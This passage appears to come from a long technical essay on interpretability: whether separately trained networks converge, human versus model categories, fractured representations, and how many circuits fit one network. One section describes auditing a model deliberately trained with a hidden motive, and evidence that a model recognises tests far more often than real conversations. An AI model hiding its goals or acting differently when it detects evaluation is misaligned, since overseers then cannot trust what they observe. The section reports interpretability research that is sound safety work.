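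Stability also passes the random-weights test that automatic descriptions failed, because the share of stable features fell sharply on an untrained GPT-2. But stability alone isn't a reason to trust a list of features. An older type of autoencoder, with about as many features active at once, had 81 per cent stable features but captured 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for the main type.

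### Do networks share structure in their weights?

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, compared weights directly. They took the same layer from many networks with the same design, subtracted the average weights, and looked for a few directions that accounted for most of the remaining variation. Using 16 directions per layer found in about 500 vision transformers, they rebuilt five other models. The rebuilt models had an average accuracy of 87.8 per cent, against 91.3 per cent for the originals. They found similar patterns in 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B and in 50 versions of Llama 3 8B.

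A shared origin could explain much of this. The adapters all modify the same base model, and the Llama models are fine-tuned versions of one original, so their units were already in the same order before they were trained on their own tasks. Kaushik and colleagues say the vision transformers had varied starting weights, but they collected these models from a public website without filtering, so it is hard to know how many are related.

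The better evidence comes from nine ResNet-50 classifiers trained from scratch on different data sets. Restricting models to a shared subspace reduced average accuracy from 81.0 to 77.9 per cent. Nine networks is a small sample, and this collection scored very low on the researchers' own measure of suitability. A subspace with enough directions can hold any network, so the result also needs a comparison with random subspaces of the same size.

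If the shared subspace is real, it may reflect the networks' design more than the world, in which case the networks would converge without natural abstractions. Kaushik and colleagues themselves suggest that architecture may matter more than other influences. A subspace also has no labels, and two networks that share one may not divide it into the same parts.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, asked whether two trained networks are the same solution written in different coordinates. Suppose network B were network A rotated by 180 degrees. Both would name every lamp correctly, but each weight in B would be the negative of the corresponding weight in A, so averaging the two would give a network of zeros. Rotating one network back before averaging avoids this.

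Transformers offer several such changes that leave the output alone. One can reorder the units in an MLP layer, reorder the attention heads or, after a small rewriting of the normalisation layers, rotate the main channel. Theus and colleagues looked for changes that lined up two networks, then moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other. The barrier at a point along the way is

loss of the mixed network − weighted average of the two original losses

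where the weights are the proportions of the mix. If the originals have losses of 3.0 and 3.2 and the halfway network has a loss of 3.1, the barrier there is zero. For pairs of independently trained vision transformers, and for pairs of GPT-2 models, they found paths with little or no barrier.

This is the strongest sign that separately trained transformers can have similar weights once someone removes the arbitrary differences. The evidence comes from networks with closely related designs trained on the same task, a much easier case than Wentworth's. One of the methods also trains the alignment to lower the loss along the path, so some of the agreement comes from optimising for it. Two networks could also match in this way without either containing a part that people recognise.

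### Robins, bats and furniture

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with people. The human data come from three classic psychology studies, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978). They cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, a robin is a typical bird, while a bat is a poor example of one.

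For each item, the researchers took the word's static embedding, which is the row of weights the model looks up for the word before any processing. They also took the activations in each layer as the model processed a sentence such as "This is a chair." They used k-means to sort the items into as many groups as people use, then scored how well the model's groups matched people's with adjusted mutual information (AMI), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

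The average AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 for the best layer of each model. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models 100 times larger. The figure for static embeddings is doubtful because, in the paper's own breakdown by model and data set, BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27 and most models score less than 0.10. The result for activations doesn't have this problem.

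Agreement was weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with human ratings of typicality. These are some of the correlations for static embeddings:

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
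| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Phi 2 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Most models had correlations below 0.2. The activations that best separated the categories usually did worse, with BERT-large falling to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. So the models recovered the broad groups much better than they recovered which members are typical. But this test uses only one distance, so it could miss typicality that a model stores along some other direction.

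Word2Vec, a simple method from 2013 that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it, also did well on the categories. Patterns of word use in human writing seem enough to produce much of the agreement, so the agreement is weak evidence that the categories are natural in Wentworth's sense.

### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues then asked how well each set of groups balances compression against meaning. Their objective, in which lower is better, is

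L = I(X;C) + β · D

I(X;C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. For |X| items in groups of size |C_c|, it equals log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ |C_c| log₂|C_c|. D, the distortion, is the average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group, and β, the weight given to distortion, is set to 1. Putting every item in one group uses no bits but causes a lot of distortion, while giving each item its own group uses the most bits and causes no distortion.

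The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress more aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these help them reason flexibly.

The comparison favours the models, though, because it measures distortion in each model's own embedding space. Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 4 and salmon at 5:

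| Groups | Bits | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| people: robin, sparrow and penguin; salmon | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |
| k-means: robin and sparrow; penguin and salmon | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

K-means looks for the groups that minimise D, so it should beat any grouping people made without seeing those distances. A fair test of human efficiency would need distances based on human judgements. Zaslavsky and colleagues, whom Shani and colleagues cite, found signs of efficient coding in people's names for colours and their categories of animals and artefacts. The result for L does show that human categories are not the tightest clusters in these models' embeddings.

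L also had no clear relation to ability. Across 13 models, its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

### Efficient models that compress differently

We can also judge compression by what a model needs to predict. The information bottleneck compares how much a representation retains about the input with how much it retains about the target, which here is the text that comes next. The amount of information retained about the input limits how much the representation can reveal about the target. A representation at this limit, or bound, retains no more about the input than it needs to reveal that much about the target.

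Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* that training brings language models' representations close to the bottleneck bound for predicting text. Models closer to the bound also tended to do better on a wide range of benchmarks. The contrast with L makes sense because L measures how tight some groups of nouns are, while the bottleneck measures whether the model kept what it needs for its task.

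Yet each of the models compressed differently, probably because of differences in data and training. Efficiency alone doesn't make learners agree. Suppose the target is two fair coin flips and a learner has room to remember only one. Remembering the first is as efficient as remembering the second, so two learners can both reach the bound while sharing no information. Learners converge only if something else leads them to keep the same information, such as the redundancy condition in the theory of natural latents.

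How efficient a compression is also depends on the target. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin gives the example of an MP3 file, which discards sounds that people can't hear and so would be a poor way to store a dog whistle. Conklin argues that later training on human preferences changes the target, and therefore what a language model should keep. If so, the same model could group things differently after such training.

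### Can words carry what is in an activation?

Lists of birds and furniture cover a small part of what a language model represents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a broader test of whether a model's activations have contents that people could put into words. It uses three copies of the model:

1. The target model stays fixed and supplies an activation.
2. The verbaliser receives that activation and writes a text about it.
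3. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training rewards the second and third copies for making the reconstruction similar to the original. In principle, the remaining error measures how much information the text has lost. Anthropic's announcement says that the reconstructions are inaccurate at first but improve with training, and that the texts become more informative. It gives no figure for how close the final reconstructions are to the originals.

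A good reconstruction would not prove that the activation consisted of human concepts. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, 200 tokens can carry up to 3,200 bits, so two copies trained together could pass numbers to each other in wording that means something else to a human reader. The usefulness of the texts has to be tested separately. In one test, auditors examined a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits. Auditors who could read the texts but not the training data identified the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools.

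In another, the texts indicated that the model recognised a test on 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The verbaliser is clearly responding to something in the activations. But it is also a language model, so it might infer from traces of the prompt that the situation looks like a test, even if the target model never did.

Anthropic lists false statements as the most important limitation. The texts sometimes mention details that were never in the prompt, such as a quotation about a white jacket. Researchers can catch these by checking the prompt, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect, so they look for recurring themes and seek other evidence. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens per activation. Each text describes one activation at one moment and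 does not identify the weights that produced that activation.

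## Can a network perform well without one orderly internal structure?

Comparisons between networks assume that each has an orderly internal structure, but a network might give excellent answers without one, or its structure might fit many descriptions equally well. Research on these possibilities deals with different questions: what a network must learn in order to perform well, what training tends to produce, and what someone can determine by examining the trained network.

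### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training leaves networks with disorganised internal representations even when they perform perfectly. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A concept is fractured if the network handles it with several disconnected mechanisms where one would do, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. Concepts are entangled if they affect each other when they should be independent, as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the leaves in the background. They call the ideal opposite a unified factored representation.

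Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. The network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel shows everything it does, and each internal unit's activations also form a picture.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose favourites, and the site altered and combined the networks behind them to make the next generation. The networks started small and grew, and visitors didn't need a target in mind. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in standard layers without changing the computation. They then started a second network of the same design from random weights and used gradient descent, the usual training method, to adjust the weights in small steps that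 reduced the error until it drew the same skull.

The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their internal structures differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the later layers, and different units handle the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has no such symmetry in any of its 12 layers before the output. Its units show irregular patches that combine into a skull only at the output.

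Changing one weight at a time makes the difference between the bred and trained networks obvious. In the bred skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another produces a wink. In a bred apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull, changing any weight just distorts the picture, and in the trained apple, the weights that alter its size also alter the stem. Kumar and colleagues printed examples that show each network at its best, and published the full set. As *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) puts it, two representations can be equivalent in everything anyone observes and still differ under intervention.

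The trained skull network may be orderly along other axes, as with lamp networks A and B. Kumar and colleagues rotated each layer to its main directions of variation, but this helped only slightly. They also changed weights along random directions, and again only the bred skull stayed recognisable. The random-direction test is good for detecting symmetry, because any mixture of symmetrical patterns is symmetrical, so rotating the axes can't hide it. It is weaker for detecting separate control of the eyes and mouth, since a random direction would mix those even in a well-organised network.

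The skulls prove that a network can perform perfectly with a disorderly interior, but they are much weaker evidence about what training usually produces. Kumar and colleagues analysed only three pictures, and training covered every pixel, so there was nothing left to generalise to and learning the symmetry would have helped little. The bred networks are also a selected group, since people tend to like regular pictures. This selection may matter more than the breeding method itself. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment that used the same method to reach fixed target pictures without human choices, and the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals.

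The skull also shows why a compressed network isn't necessarily orderly. A short description of the skull would probably use its symmetry, since drawing one half and reflecting it saves space. But giving the mouth its own control doesn't shorten the description if the mouth never moves. The smallest network that draws the skull might therefore lack the controls that make the bred network easy to understand.

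### Does this happen in larger models?

Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of fracture in language models' behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three tries, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but not the words at given positions in a sentence. The evidence is thin, because each question was tried only three times and grammar may simply have interfered with the sentence task. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with animals. Its counting may have become unified, or it may have learned enough separate cases to hide the fracture, and we can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

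One transformer learned to track the board in the game Othello from lists of moves, but it used many narrow rules, including one that applies only after a particular move when two particular squares are occupied. A version of Claude added 36 and 59 partly by roughly estimating the total. A person can read such rules one at a time, but the network may have no single part that corresponds to "the rules of Othello" or "addition". A fractured network could therefore have readable pieces but lack the concepts people expected.

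Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested whether gradient descent can produce more orderly networks with some help. They trained a second network, called a unified factored organiser, to squeeze the first network's activations through a narrow bottleneck and reconstruct them. The first network then minimised

task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. For a picture of a butterfly, one version squeezed each unit's 65,536 activations, one per pixel, into two numbers. The organiser learned only from the activations it already reconstructed best. Otherwise it might have adapted to the irregular ones instead of pushing the first network to change them. The resulting units followed the butterfly's symmetry much better than those of an ordinary trained network.

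Sheppard and colleagues also tried the method on modular division. In one ordinary run, a small transformer fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the best version of the organiser, the typical run needed about a twelfth as many steps, though this comparison doesn't count the work of training the organiser. Gradient descent therefore doesn't inevitably produce disorder. Given enough time and a penalty on large weights, ordinary training also reached an orderly solution. They leave language models to later work.

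### How many explanations fit one network?

Even an orderly network may not have a single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network passes the usual tests. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters.

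Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, so a computer can try every possible circuit. They searched in two ways:

1. Find the circuit first. They ran each circuit on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they looked for every way to label its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the activations.
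2. Start with an algorithm. They looked for units that could play the part of each step. To check a match, they copied a unit's activation from one input to another and compared the new output with the one the algorithm predicted.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The second search covered only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

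One circuit can have several interpretations, depending on which activations count as "true". Suppose a unit's value is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when one is true and 0.9 when both are true. The unit computes OR if the cut-off for "true" is 0.25, and AND if it is 0.65. Either label is acceptable if the labels of later units are consistent with it.

The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, even though the search left out the densest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce it further. Multiple valid circuits also appeared in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, with 3,209 in its last few layers alone.

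Adding noise to the inputs during training had mixed effects. These are averages per network:

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| interpretations in total | 107,000 | 285,000 |
| algorithms that fit | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| ways to fit an algorithm, in total | 9.86 | 9.89 |

Noise nearly halved the number of circuits but more than doubled the number of interpretations. The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Méloux and colleagues also trained 100 networks with the four possible inputs in unequal proportions. More even proportions led to fewer circuits and fewer interpretations in total, but more interpretations per circuit. The size of this effect is uncertain, because their straight-line fit predicts a negative number of circuits for perfectly even proportions. The number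 of algorithms that fit did not clearly change.

### Why the shortest explanation does not settle it

A compression method returns one answer even when others fit equally well. If thousands of circuits reproduce a network's behaviour, a readable result may reflect how the method chooses among them. In these experiments, more than one explanation remained even after choosing the sparsest circuits. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that a completely different explanation should be rejected just because its circuit has one more unit.

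Description length can rank the candidates, but the ranking depends on which operations the code has symbols for. XOR can be written as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or as "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". If the code has only AND, OR and NOT, the first takes four operations and the second takes five. If it also has single symbols for "not both" and "neither", each takes three. If XOR has its own symbol, the shortest description is "XOR", which doesn't show how the network computes it.

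However, the huge counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ. Those two formulas express the same idea, with "true" and "false" swapped at the intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. Many differ only in a gate's output for a combination of inputs that never reaches it. If we count gates as the same when they give the same output for every combination that occurs, the 24 reduce to six. Some real ambiguity remains, because either of two first-layer units in the same network can be interpreted as computing "A or B", and the tests give no reason to prefer one.

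### Several ways to change one answer

Language models are too large for anyone to list all their circuits, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of units. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with groups of 12, which have 4,096 subsets. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that required getting from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz copied in the 12 units' activations from a question about the first step alone. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random units never had this effect.

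The whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four, seven or eight units were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer.

This does not necessarily mean that the model has two separate mechanisms. The units' effects mostly added up, so a simple threshold could explain the result. If the right answer leads by 3.5 points and changing any of the 12 units reduces the lead by one point, changing any four will change the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the lead is 6.5 points, seven units must be changed, and any two sets of seven must overlap. The data fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was below 4, but in only four of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

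Another test shows that removing units can give a misleading picture of what they do. Setting 12 units to zero cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The units had nearly the same values for every question, so they probably didn't encode the answer, even though the model depended on them.

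Other work suggests that the choice of method affects which circuit researchers find. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components, such as whole MLP blocks, are consistent across examples of a task but not specific to it, while circuits made of single units are specific to the task but vary from example to example. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples with equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially. Drori's pruning runs also produced different circuits when their random starts differed.

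It is unclear whether such circuits are just different views of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found signs of the same non-uniqueness in language models of up to 1.4 billion weights, and its title suggests that the circuits do share a mechanism. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

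### What must a good classifier represent?

There are also theoretical reasons to expect some order. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, rely on a theorem that certain classifiers recover the variables underlying their data up to a linear transformation. If *g* turns those variables into data and *f* turns data into activations, the combined map from variables to activations is linear. The 2025 version by Klindt and colleagues sets out what this requires:

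- The data come from hidden variables through a process of a particular kind, in which each class forms a cluster.
- It is possible to work back from the data to the variables, and all the variables matter for the task.
- The network and its final linear classifier reach the lowest possible cross-entropy loss.
- The layer has as many dimensions as there are variables.

Any two classifiers that meet these conditions must learn the same variables, though the variables may be mixed in different ways, as in lamp networks A and B. Klindt and colleagues propose undoing the mixing with sparse coding, which explains each activation using few features.

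The two steps cannot yet be combined, because the theorem requires as many dimensions as variables, while superposition means having fewer, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. Real training also stops short of the lowest possible loss. Even if every condition held, the theorem covers only the activations in one layer, not the weights that produce them, so a network could reach an orderly final layer through a patchwork like the one in the trained skull network. The variables also don't have to be human concepts, since that is a separate, optional assumption.

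*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) goes further and proves that if activations are, in a precise sense, sums of accessible features, only one set of features fits. The paper notes that readers might take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption. Sparse autoencoders often find different features when trained twice on the same model. Either the assumption is false or the autoencoders are poor at finding the right features, and Klindt and colleagues suggest it may be the second.

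### When does training line concepts up?

A theorem about perfect classifiers doesn't show what happens during training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked this out exactly for a simple case with two shapes and two colours. Subtracting the average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives a "shape" direction, and the same calculation for blue shapes gives a second. If the network represents shape independently of colour, the two directions have a cosine similarity, α, of 1.

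In a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, α ends up at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Here ν measures the strength of patterns that depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to the strength of shape alone. Its value is ν_x for the inputs and ν_y for the training targets. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6. If ν_x rises to 1, α falls to 0.33. But if the targets represent shape and colour separately, ν_y is zero and α is 1 whatever the inputs are.

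The network can also be more orderly during training than at the end. Smaller starting weights bring α closer to 1 during training, and α can stay there for a very long time before falling to its final value. When the targets are more orderly than the inputs, extra layers raise that final value.

ReLU weakens the guarantee. In very wide networks with one ReLU layer, separate targets are enough only if the inputs represent combinations no more strongly than shape. When combinations are much stronger, α can approach −1, where the shape direction for red objects is the reverse of the one for blue objects.

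These solutions assume only two concepts, very symmetrical data and a final layer that is always perfectly adjusted. Experiments with small image networks still showed the predicted effects of depth and starting weights. Yang and colleagues also proved that ReLU and one similar function never improve this alignment within a layer and usually weaken it. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a language model, by temporarily removing the nonlinearity from one MLP block. Alignment improved for all 18 concepts tested, each defined by word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". Simple classifiers trained on the activations then did at least as well on new cases as before for 17 of the 18, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

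Whether a network represents a concept as a clean direction depends partly on the task, because labels that name shape and colour separately already contain the division researchers later find in the network.

### Is one useful explanation enough?

Researchers could accept that many explanations fit a network and use any that works. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian form, which use different basic quantities to make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic position for neural networks, in which an explanation only has to predict what the network does and help people control it. By this standard, the decomposition that let Vigouroux and Sharkey swap "np" and "pd" succeeded, even if another would have worked as well.

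This is a reasonable goal for many purposes, but it gives up on finding the network's own concepts. It also makes an explanation only as reliable as the range of cases used to test it. Yavuz found that changing a group of units had similar effects when the question was reworded, but much weaker effects on other questions. Fracture would make this problem worse. If a network uses one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another in physics, correcting the first doesn't correct the second. Tests in new contexts can reveal other mechanisms for the same task, but they can't prove that none remain.
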